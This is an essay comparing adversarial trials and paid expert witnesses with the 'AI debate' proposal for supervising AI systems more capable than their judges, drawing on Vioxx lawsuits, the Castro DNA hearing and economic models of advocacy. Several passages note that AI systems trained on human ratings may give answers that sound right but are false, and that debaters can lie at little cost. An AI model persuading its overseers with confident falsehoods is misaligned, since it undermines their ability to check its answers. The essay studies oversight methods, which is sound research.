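# Adversarial trials and partisan expert witnesses as a precedent for AI debate

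## Trials, paid experts and the AI debate proposal

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and that verdict determines each system's reward in training. The researchers who proposed the method in 2018 compared it to English and American trials in which two expert witnesses, one working for each side, try to convince a jury.

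Courts have long experience with that scene, much of it unhappy. Golan, in *The history of scientific expert testimony in the English courtroom*, traces conflicting scientific testimony back at least two centuries and finds that lawyers and scientists have quarrelled over it for at least 150 years. If trials are a good comparison for AI debate, that quarrel is evidence about whether AI debate will work.

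An expert witness has special knowledge that entitles them to give a court their opinion, while an ordinary witness may report only what they saw or heard. A partisan expert is one whom a party to the case chooses and pays, while a court-appointed expert answers to the court. The fact-finder is the jury or trial judge who decides the disputed facts.

Legal systems differ in how they bring experts and fact-finders together. In adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, the court directs the investigation and questions the witnesses. The United States is the standard example of adversarial procedure. American lawyers often call German civil procedure inquisitorial. That label is adequate here, though German parties still choose what to claim and what evidence to offer.

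### One drug in two courts

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for over 18 months than among patients on a placebo. *The Vioxx Litigation* (Tigar 2016) reports that Merck faced about 17,000 lawsuits in the United States by the autumn of 2006. Most of them depended on whether Vioxx had caused a particular patient's heart attack. A clinical trial cannot settle that by itself, because it can show that a drug raises the rate of heart attacks across thousands of patients but not which of those heart attacks the drug caused.

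Carol Ernst's case, tried in Texas in 2005, was the first of these to reach a jury. Her husband Robert had taken Vioxx for nearly eight months when he died in his sleep at 59. According to the autopsy, he died of an irregular heartbeat resulting from clogged arteries. Although the autopsy found no blood clot, her lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that Vioxx had produced one and that the clot had caused a heart attack, which disturbed his heartbeat.

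In an American civil trial, the parties find the experts. *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation* (Timmerbeil, 2003) describes how a party routinely looks for an expert who supports its view, pays that expert, and has its lawyer prepare the expert to testify. In a survey of 529 Californian civil trials from the mid-1980s, which Timmerbeil cites, experts testified in 86%, with an average of 3.3 per trial. Federal trial judges may also appoint their own experts, but 81% of those who answered another survey had never done so.

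The parties' lawyers also ask the questions. Each side examines its own witnesses, and then the other side cross-examines them, using leading questions to get definite answers. Merck's lawyers called Thomas Wheeler, the head pathologist at Baylor College of Medicine. According to the news report in KevinMD's *Battle of the expert witnesses in the Vioxx trial* (2005), Wheeler told the jurors that Vioxx could not have caused Ernst's death and that blocked arteries had made Ernst a "walking time bomb". Lanier began by calling one of Merck's scientists, the physician Nancy Santanello, and questioned her on parts of five days. He took her line by line through a warning letter in which the US drug regulator accused Merck of misrepresenting Vioxx's safety. The cardiologist Eric Topol, a prominent critic of the drug, refused to work for either side in the Vioxx cases, so the lawyers recorded his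 testimony in advance and played it to juries.

The trial judge ruled on which evidence the jurors could hear and instructed them on the law, but the jurors decided the question of cause. PBS News Hour's *Merck Found Liable in Death of Texas Man in First Vioxx Trial* (2005) reports that they deliberated for ten and a half hours. They awarded Carol Ernst about $253 million, which a statutory cap cut to $26.1 million. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Carol A. Ernst* (2009), the Fourteenth Court of Appeals overturned the whole award. It held that the evidence of causation was legally insufficient, meaning that reasonable jurors could not have reached that verdict on what they had heard.

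A German claimant brought much the same question to the regional court in Koblenz. He was 73, had taken Vioxx for just under eleven months by his own account, and had a heart attack in January 2002 while shovelling snow. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, describes the proceedings in its ruling *Arzneimittelhaftung* ("liability for medicines", 2010). The regional court put its own question about the cause of the heart attack to a court-appointed expert, Professor K. (the ruling gives only the initial). K. wrote in a report that Vioxx was not very likely to have been the sole cause, and that the unaccustomed exertion might well have contributed substantially. The claimant never asked the court to summon K. to explain the report. The court relied on the report and the medical studies K. had discussed, and concluded that the claimant had not proved Vioxx to be even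 a contributing cause. He lost there and on both appeals.

In Germany, the court does most of what the parties do in Texas. Under the code translated in *Legal Evidence in Germany*, the court selects the experts, decides how many it needs, directs their work and determines the facts on which they base their reports, but it must accept an expert the parties agree on. A statute sets the expert's fee, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Find an expert*, and the losing party ends up paying it, according to Timmerbeil. At a hearing, the trial judge questions the expert first. The parties may also ask questions, but German law has no cross-examination. A lawyer who attacks the expert also criticizes the judge's choice of expert in front of the judge, and Timmerbeil describes the parties' questioning as polite.

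A German party may still hire an expert privately. The report generally counts as part of that party's submission, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) explains, and does not have the standing of the court-appointed expert's evidence. The trial judge makes the final decision and must give reasons for following or departing from the court-appointed expert's view. Timmerbeil cites studies in which German courts followed their experts in 95% of cases.

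The two men differed in age, health and what they were doing when their hearts failed, and nobody knows for certain what Vioxx did to either of them. Their lawsuits therefore don't show that the German court got the right answer straight away and the Texan one took four years longer. American juries also disagreed with each other. Tigar counts about a dozen Vioxx trials in 2005 and 2006, with verdicts about evenly divided, though the patients in those cases differed too.

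Timmerbeil avoids this difficulty by imagining the same case in both countries. A patient called Paul develops pains after an operation. The operation caused the pains according to the method of analysis most specialists use, but not according to the method a minority use. In America, Paul hires an expert from the majority, the hospital hires one from the minority, and the jury must choose between them without the knowledge to check either. In Germany, the trial judge picks an expert from a list. In Timmerbeil's example, the judge picks a well-known supporter of the minority method, who leaves the other method out of her report. Paul loses, and the judge may never learn that most specialists use a different method.

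### How English courts came to hear paid experts

Lawyers usually date the modern expert witness to *Folkes v Chadd*, an English case of 1782 about a silted-up harbour at Wells in Norfolk. The harbour commissioners blamed the embankments of two local landowners. The landowners blamed natural causes and hired the engineer John Smeaton to investigate. Both sides had tried to engage him, according to ICE's *How John Smeaton helped transform expert testimony*. His report found that the harbour's decay was mostly natural, which supported his clients' case. One trial judge excluded the report as speculation because it offered theory, and courts wanted observation. On appeal Lord Mansfield admitted it, reasoning that on such a question "such men as Mr. Smeaton alone can judge".

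Mansfield's ruling is better seen as the authority that later lawyers cited for an existing practice than as the starting point of expert evidence, which is how Judiciary NI's *Macfadyen Lecture 2024* (2024) still presents the case. Before 1782, courts could put experts on the jury or consult them as advisers, and parties could already call them as witnesses, according to Times Higher Education's *Silt deposits scientists in key position near bench*. Golan's later book shows, according to the review in American Scientist (2004), that English courts had already accepted experts under the parties' control when the dispute over Wells arose.

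### The supervision problem

AI debate is a response to a problem much like the jury's. A common way to train an AI system is to have people rate what it does and adjust it to do more of what they rate highly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can demonstrate or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can judge others without being able to perform them. Few people could control a robot's joints through a backflip, for example, but most can tell a good backflip from a bad one. On a third kind of task, people can do neither, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

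*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) takes one of its examples from the law. Judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. People without that knowledge will sometimes give high ratings to answers that sound right but are wrong. A system that learns from such ratings need not intend to deceive anyone. It may simply have, as Irving and Askell put it, no notion of truth separate from what people say is best. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, the term for methods by which people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

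### The rules of the debate game

The idea is to have a second AI system look for the flaws that the person would miss. Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version of the game in the following five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The debate judge, a person in the original proposal, reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
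5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the winner of a debate scores 1 and the loser scores −1, for example, the scores always add up to zero. A debater therefore gains nothing by letting its opponent's mistake pass, and it may win if it can show the mistake to the debate judge.

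Irving and colleagues illustrate how a debate works with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the debate judge leans toward Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which had not occurred to the judge. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. By then the judge has learned about passports from two debaters who were each trying to win, and has had to assess only one small point at a time.

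The debaters learn from the verdict through self-play, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a system improves by repeatedly playing against itself. The training algorithm treats a win as a reward and adjusts the system toward the kind of play that wins. People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Once training is over, the system can stop after the second step and give its answer without a debate, because the earlier debates have already shaped how it answers.

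This training loop never checks the winning answer against the truth, so the system learns to give whatever kind of answer judges reliably favour, whether true or merely confident. The proposal therefore rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, they hope that at the game's equilibria, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, but say that experiments must test whether it holds in a given setting.

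Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. If judges do no better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent has added nothing. The courtroom equivalent of consultancy would be a jury that heard Carol Ernst's experts but not Merck's. Professor K. in Koblenz faced no rival expert either, but was not much like a consultant, because the court asked K. a question without saying which answer to defend.

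### Where the courtroom comparison comes from

The comparison with expert witnesses dates from the proposal's first public appearance, in OpenAI's May 2018 post *AI safety via debate*. The post suggested that a person might be able to tell which of two AI systems had the better argument even when both understood the problem better than the person did. It likened this to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury.

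Irving and colleagues are more guarded. They bring up legal argument just after listing ways in which debate differs from it, including that no debater has to defend an answer it did not choose. They still call human adversarial debate a useful analogy, and single out legal argument because it also involves experts explaining technical matters to judges and juries who do not know the field. They add that a better understanding of when legal arguments do and do not reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines. They cite no legal research at that point, so they offer the comparison only as a suggestion about where to look.

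Lawyers disagree about how well adversarial trials work, and there are three competing views of them as a precedent for AI debate. The first is that a contest exposes falsehood, because each side has the motive and the means to find what is wrong with the other's case. The second is that a contest rewards persuasion, and that a neutral inquiry with experts who answer to the court works better. The third is that trials have serious faults but AI debate can avoid them, because its designers write the rules and choose what the debaters gain by winning.

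## The view that a contest exposes falsehood

People who could lose money or liberty because of a false statement have a strong reason to find out what is wrong with it. Defenders of adversarial procedure think this motive helps courts find the truth more than a neutral official's diligence does. Lawyers first argued for this view from experience, and economists later built models that help show when it holds.

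Some people defend adversarial trials on grounds other than accuracy. Freedman, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, describes the American system as a core of basic rights that protect the dignity of the individual. On that view, an accused person may deserve an advocate even if advocates make verdicts less accurate. This is not a reason to use AI debate, whose purpose is to get true answers.

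### Two arguments from lawyers

In the best-known American treatise on the law of evidence, John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He reasoned that a friendly lawyer asks only about what helps, so the witness tells only part of what they know. The opposing lawyer wants the rest, including the circumstances that qualify the story and any reason to distrust the witness. Mark Lanier's questioning of Merck's scientist about the regulator's warning letter served this purpose, since Merck's own lawyers had no reason to dwell on the letter.

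Shortly after the famous line, Wigmore also warned that a lawyer can use cross-examination to "make the truth appear like falsehood". Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, quote both remarks and model how cross-examination affects verdicts. In a simple version, a plaintiff looks for evidence and shows the court whatever helps their case. The court cannot tell whether the plaintiff has withheld anything. The defendant, who is about to lose, asks questions designed to suggest that the plaintiff has, and some honest plaintiffs end up looking as if they did.

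In this model, cross-examination alone doesn't change the chance of a wrong verdict on a given body of evidence. It replaces some wrong verdicts for the plaintiff with wrong verdicts for the defendant. The plaintiff, who is now less likely to win, also puts less effort into finding evidence, so verdicts get worse overall. If the plaintiff's own lawyer may then ask follow-up questions (re-examination), verdicts on a given body of evidence become more accurate than they would be without cross-examination. But the plaintiff still has less reason to investigate, so overall accuracy can rise or fall.

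Wigmore's claim therefore holds only if, at a minimum, the other side gets to answer. AI debate meets this condition because the debaters take turns. Some later designs also let a debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, was more interested in how the person deciding a case thinks. In a 1958 report for the American bar and law schools, and in an essay called *The Adversary System*, he described a trial judge who has to investigate a case alone. The file is confusing at first, but soon the judge seems to see a familiar pattern and labels the case, for example as one about a careless driver or a failed business deal. The judge needs some theory to know what to look for next, but then notices evidence that fits the label and tends to overlook evidence that doesn't. As a result, the judge comes to treat a working guess as a conclusion before hearing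 everything.

Fuller thought this could happen to conscientious judges as well as lazy ones. His remedy was to have two advocates keep rival readings of the case in front of the judge until the hearing ends. He also doubted that one person could make the best case for each side and then weigh the two with detachment. Timmerbeil's imaginary patient Paul had the kind of bad luck that worried Fuller. An expert working for Paul would have told the German judge about the majority's method.

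Fuller argued from his knowledge of courts and arbitration, though psychologists have since tested the idea in the laboratory. His argument supports only part of adversarial procedure. It gives a reason to have someone speak for each side, but a court could assign that job to two salaried officials who gain nothing by winning. The argument for giving the speakers a stake in the result comes from economists.

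### Hidden facts and opposed interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked how much a decision maker can learn from people who care about the decision. The parties in their model can withhold facts but cannot lie, as if all their evidence were documents that a court could authenticate.

A shrewd decision maker may not need a contest. Suppose a seller holds a certificate that grades a machine from 1 to 5, and the buyer knows that the certificate exists. A seller with a 5 will show it. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller has a 4 at best, so a seller with a 4 will also show it rather than let the buyer assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so the buyer can infer their grade too. The buyer learns the grade from one self-interested person, but only by knowing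 what there is to disclose and treating silence as bad news.

Milgrom and Roberts also consider a naive decision maker. As Beniers, Dur and Swank explain in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003), this person learns a fact only when somebody presents it, and infers nothing from what the parties leave out. Such a person does need a contest. Suppose they have to set damages in a lawsuit and would award $100,000 if they heard no evidence. Both parties have all four relevant documents. Two would raise the award, by $40,000 and $20,000, and two would lower it, by $30,000 and $10,000. If only the claimant appears, the claimant shows the two helpful documents and gets $160,000. If both parties appear, the defendant shows the other two and the award is $120,000, the same as if the decision maker had read the whole file.

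The argument still works when the facts do not add up so neatly. If the award based on what the parties have disclosed so far is higher than the one full disclosure would produce, the defendant gains by disclosing everything that remains, and if it is lower, the claimant does. One side therefore stands to gain from further disclosure until the award matches the one full disclosure would produce. Some facts may stay hidden at that point, but disclosing them all would not change the award.

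This result is impressive because the decision maker does nothing clever. It also explains why the first view of trials appeals to people who want to supervise AI systems, because a debate judge will often not know which facts exist and so will not notice when one is missing. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. They add that in some other settings, competition is enough only if the decision maker is also a sophisticated sceptic.

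A contest exposes falsehood only if the parties are opposed on the point that matters. Suppose two makers of the same drug sue each other over who should compensate the patients it injured. Each wants the other to pay, but both may prefer that the court never learns how early the industry knew of the danger. If so, neither will bring it up, and a naive decision maker won't find out.

Each party must also have access to the facts that help it. If only the claimant has the document worth $30,000 to the defendant, the defendant cannot show it and the award stays too high. The economist Kim, who compared adversarial and inquisitorial systems in a similar model, calls it an important assumption that both litigants can draw on the same source of information. A sceptical decision maker could try to correct for unequal access by assuming that a silent claimant is hiding something. But a silent party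 may have found nothing, and in Fluet and Lanzi's model the court cannot tell whether it has.

Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let the parties misrepresent the evidence at a cost. The two parties then never both testify. One testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter expected. Each procedure beats the other under some conditions, so the model does not support a general preference for a contest. An AI debater can write a false sentence as easily as a true one, so lying has no downside for it unless somebody catches it. Milgrom and Roberts's assumption that parties cannot lie therefore fits AI debate only where the debate judge can check a statement directly, for example by opening the document that a debater has quoted.

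Milgrom and Roberts assume a decision maker who is naive about people's motives but knows exactly what a document implies once it is presented. This perfect competence with evidence seems to be the hardest assumption to carry over to AI debate. The jurors in Carol Ernst's case were not in that position when they had to work out what an autopsy showed about a blood clot. A contest may put every relevant fact in front of a jury or a debate judge and still leave them unable to interpret those facts.

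### Paying someone to look for both sides

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have their information. In real disputes someone has to find it, which takes time and money. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how a decision maker should pay people to do that work. As Beniers and colleagues summarise the argument, a decision is easier to verify than the information behind it, so the decision maker has to tie the pay to the decision. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages are paid in roughly this way, because they earn their fee if the client wins, however good or bad their arguments were.

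Suppose a city divides its health budget equally between two hospitals unless it finds a reason to favour one. There may be a fact that favours the northern hospital and another that favours the southern one. A search for each fact succeeds with probability 0.5. If both facts are found, they cancel out and the split stays equal. The city hires one investigator and pays a fee only if the split changes, because an investigator who did no work would also leave it equal.

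An investigator who searches for one of the facts earns the fee with probability 0.5. If the investigator searches for both, only finding exactly one of them earns the fee. The chance of finding only the northern fact is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of finding only the southern fact is the same, so the total is still 0.5. The second search only adds work, so the investigator will never make it, however large the fee.

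The city can solve the problem by hiring two advocates. It pays one only if the northern hospital wins, and the other only if the southern hospital wins. Each advocate wins if they find a fact and the other does not, which has a probability of 0.25. If a search costs K, a prize of 4K gives each advocate an expected payment of K, which just covers the search. The city therefore expects to pay 2K in total, the cost of the two searches.

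The same reasoning applies to other probabilities. If each search succeeds with probability *x*, one search earns the fee with probability *x* and two searches earn it with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second figure is larger only when *x* is below 0.5. With *x* at 0.3, a large enough fee will persuade a single investigator to search twice, but the city then expects to pay 3.5K, whereas two advocates would still do the work for its cost of 2K.

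This arithmetic assumes that the investigator decides on both searches in advance. An investigator who can make them one at a time will look for the second fact only if the first search fails, so the city still never gets both facts. Unlike Fuller's judge, who stopped looking because a theory seemed to fit, this investigator stops because continuing would earn no more money.

If the city can recognise good evidence and pay for it directly, it has no reason to use advocates. It could offer one investigator 2K for each fact found, and the investigator would look for both. Advocates are therefore useful to a decision maker who cannot tell how well somebody has researched a question. The judge in an AI debate is in much the same position, and would need the debate much less if they could grade an AI system's research directly. This also suggests a problem with rewarding a single AI adviser for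 changing the judge's mind, since the adviser gains nothing from evidence that cancels out its own.

The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model have an easier job in some respects than real ones, because they never come across evidence for the other side. An advocate who did would want to hide it, which could leave the status quo in place when it ought to change. A lone investigator who finds evidence for both sides has a similar temptation, since the investigator can hide one piece and collect the fee.

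Timing also causes trouble. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods and let each advocate see what the other has found. Suppose the northern advocate finds a fact in the first period. The southern advocate can then achieve an equal split at best, and will give up if that pays nothing. To keep both working, the decision maker has to pay for an equal split too. An advocate could then hope to be paid without searching, so winning has to pay enough extra to make the search worthwhile, and both advocates can expect to earn more than their work costs them. Beniers and colleagues find that it is cheaper to have the advocates search in turn, with the second advocate's pay depending on what the first one found, but the decision then takes longer or rests on less information.

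The advocates also need enough at stake to search for evidence. Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019), in *Searching for evidence*, study a firm that wants approval for a merger and a regulator that wants to block it. The firm has much more at stake. In a complicated case it is likely to find more evidence whatever the regulator does, so the regulator may not search at all. Limiting the number of issues that either side may investigate can then lead to better decisions, because it gives the regulator a reason to search. In theory, AI debate avoids this problem because its zero-sum scoring gives both debaters equal stakes.

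### Deciding when neither side has proof

A fact-finder must often decide a case in which neither party has proved anything. Courts handle this with the burden of proof, a rule that determines which party then loses. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that this rule gives adversarial procedure an advantage. He finds that an arbitrator who hears the two parties does better than one who investigates alone, even assuming that the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

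A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the truth is equally likely to favour the claimant or the defendant. If it favours the claimant, the claimant finds proof 90% of the time. If it favours the defendant, the defendant finds proof only 30% of the time. Each party shows any proof that helps it. If neither party shows any, the arbitrator should decide for the defendant, because the claimant would probably have found proof if the truth had favoured it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the better-informed party. It gives the wrong result only when the truth favours the claimant and the claimant has missed the proof, which happens in 5% of cases.

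An arbitrator who investigates alone, and is as well informed as the two parties on average, discovers the truth 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time the arbitrator has to guess, and half of those guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 20%, four times as high.

The advantage depends on knowing which party is better informed. An arbitrator who put the burden on the defendant in this example would be wrong 35% of the time, and would have done better to investigate alone. The advantage also shrinks as the parties become more alike. If each found proof 60% of the time, the error rate would be 20% under both procedures. AI debate usually sets a system against a copy of itself, and the two copies know much the same things, so the debate judge has little to gain by placing the burden of proof on one of them.

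### A faulty DNA match

In February 1987, Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter were stabbed to death. Police in New York arrested a man named Castro and found what looked like bloodstains on his watch. He said the blood was his own. A company called Lifecodes compared DNA from the stains with Ponce's and declared a match.

DNA identification was new and looked impressive. In *People v. Castro* (1989), the trial judge, Gerald Sheindlin, noted that he knew of no court that had found DNA evidence to fail New York's test for new scientific methods, which asks whether scientists in the field generally accept them. According to the Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017), defence lawyers rarely challenged DNA evidence, and a challenge could cost more than they or their clients could afford. Castro's lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, did challenge it, and Scheck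 told the Academy of Achievement that they were suspicious from the start because Lifecodes had not published peer-reviewed articles or done some of the basic research needed to validate its methods.

The hearing on whether to admit the evidence lasted 12 weeks and filled about 5,000 pages of transcript. Five experts testified for the prosecution and five for the defence. They agreed that DNA could in principle identify people. The laboratory cuts the DNA into fragments, sorts the fragments by length and marks some of them with radioactive probes, which leave dark bands on X-ray film. If two samples come from the same person, their bands should line up.

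The defence experts examined what Lifecodes had done. On one film, Ponce's sample had three bands and the sample from the watch had five, three of which lined up with hers. If the other two came from human DNA, the blood on the watch was not Ponce's. They might have come from bacteria, but the laboratory's own checks for bacterial DNA did not support this. Lifecodes had not run the further tests that could have settled the matter, and by the hearing it was too late to do so. The laboratory had also tried to determine the sex of the person whose blood was on the watch without including both male and female samples for comparison. It had used one rule to decide whether two samples matched and a different rule to calculate how common the matching pattern was in the population, so its figures for how rare the match was were unreliable.

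Judges in two earlier New York cases had accepted that a badly performed test would produce no result. Sheindlin now had evidence that contamination could produce extra bands, which an expert might misread. He ruled that the prosecution could not tell a jury that the blood matched Ponce's. The case is strong evidence for the view that a contest exposes falsehood, because the defence had both a motive to look for mistakes and access to the laboratory's films. Sheindlin recommended that in future whoever offers DNA evidence should hand over the films, the laboratory notebooks and a list of known errors, so that the other side can check the work.

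The contest was also selective. The same tests indicated that the blood was not Castro's, which contradicted what he had told the police. Scheck says the defence never contested this finding, and none of the experts at the hearing disputed it. Sheindlin ruled that a jury could hear it, but Castro pleaded guilty later in 1989, so no jury heard any of the evidence. The defence had exposed bad laboratory work, but such work can sometimes lead to a true conclusion, and Castro's plea makes it quite possible that the blood was Ponce's after all.

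The contest deserves only part of the credit. Castro's lawyers gave scientists a reason to look closely at the films, but the scientists reached their agreement by talking to each other outside court. Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist, had testified for the prosecution that DNA identification was reliable. At a scientific meeting, Scheck and Neufeld talked to him about the evidence and also talked to Eric Lander, a geneticist who testified for the defence. The expert witnesses then met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement about serious flaws they saw in Lifecodes' analysis. At the hearing, the defence recalled Roberts and another prosecution expert, Carl Dobkin, and both testified that the test with the extra bands was inconclusive. The wider argument over DNA evidence ended similarly. Lander had been one of the best-known critics of forensic laboratories, and in 1994 he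 and his former opponent, Bruce Budowle of the FBI, wrote a joint article declaring the dispute over (BioWorld, 1994).

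## The view that a contest rewards persuasion and a neutral inquiry does better

By the end of the hearing about Castro's watch, experts from both sides agreed that a crucial test was inconclusive. Fact-finders rarely get such agreement. In *Expert Evidence*, Gross (1991) studied the 529 Californian trials that Timmerbeil cites and found opposing experts from the same general field in 57% of them, most often doctors contradicting other doctors. Critics of adversarial procedure doubt that jurors without medical training can choose well between them, and suspect that jurors believe whichever expert is more persuasive.

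### Hand's objection

Learned Hand, later one of America's most admired judges, made the classic statement of this objection in 1901. Hand argued that an expert supplies general truths from specialised experience, such as what a blocked artery can do to a heartbeat. If two experts supply opposite general truths, the jurors have to judge between them, but a court needs experts only because jurors are "incompetent for such a task" (quoted in Haack, *The Expert Witness*, 2015). Carol Ernst's jurors had to decide whether a blood clot could have killed her husband although the autopsy found none, and each side needed a pathologist because the jurors did not know enough medicine to answer that unaided.

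Haack explains why it is difficult for jurors to compare the reasons experts give for their conclusions. The reasons come in technical language and rest on background assumptions that a layperson cannot check. Even deciding which evidence is relevant takes knowledge of the subject. When a car park collapses, for example, most people do not know whether the exact composition of the concrete matters. An expert hired by one party is also unlikely to volunteer information that would hurt that party. Jurors may then rely on how credible each expert seems, which Saks (2023) calls "more of an illusion than a solution".

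Lawyers complained about paid experts long before Hand. Gross quotes an English treatise of 1848 in which John Pitt Taylor warned against several kinds of witness, including women, whom he thought too fond of the marvellous. Taylor suspected that expert witnesses deserved the least credit, because their views so easily came to match the wishes of whoever called them. Gross remarks that this is the only one of Taylor's stereotypes that has lasted. Psychologists have since measured how far working for one side shifts an expert's opinion. Even Wigmore, who praised cross-examination highly, wrote in 1923 that honourable professionals dreaded the witness box and had no respect for the law's methods of investigation.

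Hand's remedy was an expert or board of experts, called by neither side, who would tell the jury which general truths applied and leave it to decide the remaining facts. Jurors would not have to choose between opposing experts, but someone would still have to select the neutral ones.

### Lawyers who want to win

Hand's objection would stand even if every lawyer and expert were honest. Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, was more worried about what lawyers do on purpose. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he contrasted the "truth" theory, that a court should get as close as it can to the actual facts, with the "fight" theory, that a trial is a civilised substitute for a brawl and each lawyer should try to win it. Frank saw some sense in the view of adversarial procedure's defenders that the fight produces the truth, but he also described lawyers coaching their own witnesses and rattling honest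 but timid ones on the other side. He compared the result to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

Marvin Frankel took up Frank's argument in a lecture, *The Search for Truth* (Frankel, 1975), after nine years as a federal trial judge. He argues that in many trials the two sides contradict each other on the facts, such as whether a driver went through a red light, so one lawyer can win only if the court gets the facts wrong. That lawyer cannot knowingly use perjured evidence but can stop a question just before the awkward answer, make an accurate witness look unreliable, or shop around for an obliging expert. The same methods, which Frankel calls "equally lethal for heroes and villains", can also expose a liar.

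Frankel also points out that historians, geographers and doctors need to find facts too, but don't do it by hiring two partisans. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a contest is plainly the best method. Scientists do argue with each other a great deal, but usually not on behalf of a client.

As a trial judge, Frankel had tried to correct the lawyers' distortions by asking questions himself, and had mostly given it up. An American trial judge has not investigated the case and sees it from what he calls a "peak of Olympian ignorance". The judge may expose a fact that one side is hiding but miss a worse one on the other side, or pursue an idea that both lawyers have already checked and dropped. Jurors may also take the judge's questions as hints about how to decide.

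Frankel's evidence is mostly his own experience and conversations with other judges, and he admits that many of his factual claims are neither quantified nor tightly documented. He would have kept the contest but made truth the lawyers' first duty, and he drafted a rule requiring them to report relevant evidence they did not intend to use.

### The German advantage

John Langbein, an American legal historian, went further in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), proposing that American judges take over the gathering of evidence from the parties' lawyers. He dismissed Wigmore's praise of cross-examination as "nothing more than an article of faith" (quoted in Bryant, *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*).

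His strongest material concerns expert witnesses. He reported that American trial lawyers called them "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune. Lawyers also choose which experts testify. A careful expert who sees merit on both sides is of little use to either, so the jury may never hear from the person best placed to help it.

In Germany the court chooses the expert, looking first to people whom a public body has certified in their field. A party can object to an expert on the same grounds as to a judge, such as a financial tie to the other side. Both parties receive the written report and may challenge it, if necessary with help from an expert of their own. If the report is still unsatisfactory, the judge can commission another. Langbein thought these safeguards kept court-appointed experts careful, and that those who hoped for more appointments had a reason to impress judges with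 their fairness.

Langbein also thought the German order of proceedings saved a great deal of work, an argument Gross (1987) summarises in a reply to him, *The American Advantage*. An American trial usually happens all at once, so each side must prepare for everything that might come up. A German judge hears the most promising witness first and may be able to decide the case after that. If not, the judge holds another hearing and tries something else. One person does the questioning, and only as much as the case needs.

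Langbein's model is still partly a contest, because German parties choose what evidence to offer and, according to Chambers' *Litigation 2026*, the court considers nothing else. But the parties do not control how the court hears that evidence or who counts as an expert.

Gross accepted that German litigation was quicker and cheaper. He questioned whether efficiency is a virtue in a court at all, though he admitted that he had not entirely convinced himself. He found Langbein's belief that German courts get the facts right more often plausible but unproven, because anyone can time a trial, but hardly anyone has independent knowledge of what really happened. Damaska had raised the same difficulty twelve years earlier in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. It applies equally to the claim that adversarial trials are more accurate.

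Spamann compared whole countries in *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement* and found no systematic difference in cost or duration between the first-instance courts of common law countries (those with legal systems derived from England's) and those of civil law countries (the Continental tradition). This makes it doubtful that judge-led procedure in itself explains Germany's savings. On a subjective measure of how well courts enforce contracts, the German and Scandinavian groups of civil law countries did better than the common law countries, and the French group did worse. If these ratings are right, the quality of judge-led systems varies widely.

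Some defenders replied that German methods would not suit Americans. Oscar Chase argued that American cultural traits stood in the way of adopting them, and Langbein (1997) answered in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law* that such stereotypes were an excuse for keeping bad procedures. The dispute has little bearing on AI debate because it is about whether a procedure suits American culture.

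Fuller's worry about the lone investigator is a more serious reply. Damaska notes that a judge needs some idea of the case to question a witness usefully, so judges in Continental criminal trials usually receive a file beforehand. The file remedies the ignorance Frankel complained of, but it also gives the judge a theory of the case before the first witness has spoken.

Neutral officials may also have interests. In *Forum Selling Abroad*, Bechtold, Frankenreiter and Klerman (2019) found that German courts competed to attract cases by favouring plaintiffs, who choose where to sue. Some routinely granted injunctions against the press without hearing its side. Others refused to pause patent infringement cases while another court examined whether the patent was valid. Court administrators took a more active part in attracting cases than their American counterparts. The study concerns procedural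 favours and does not show that court-appointed experts slant their reports, but it undermines the assumption that a judge whom neither party pays wants only the truth.

Even Gross, who defended inefficient litigation in 1987, wrote in 1991 that he did not like the common law's way of using experts.

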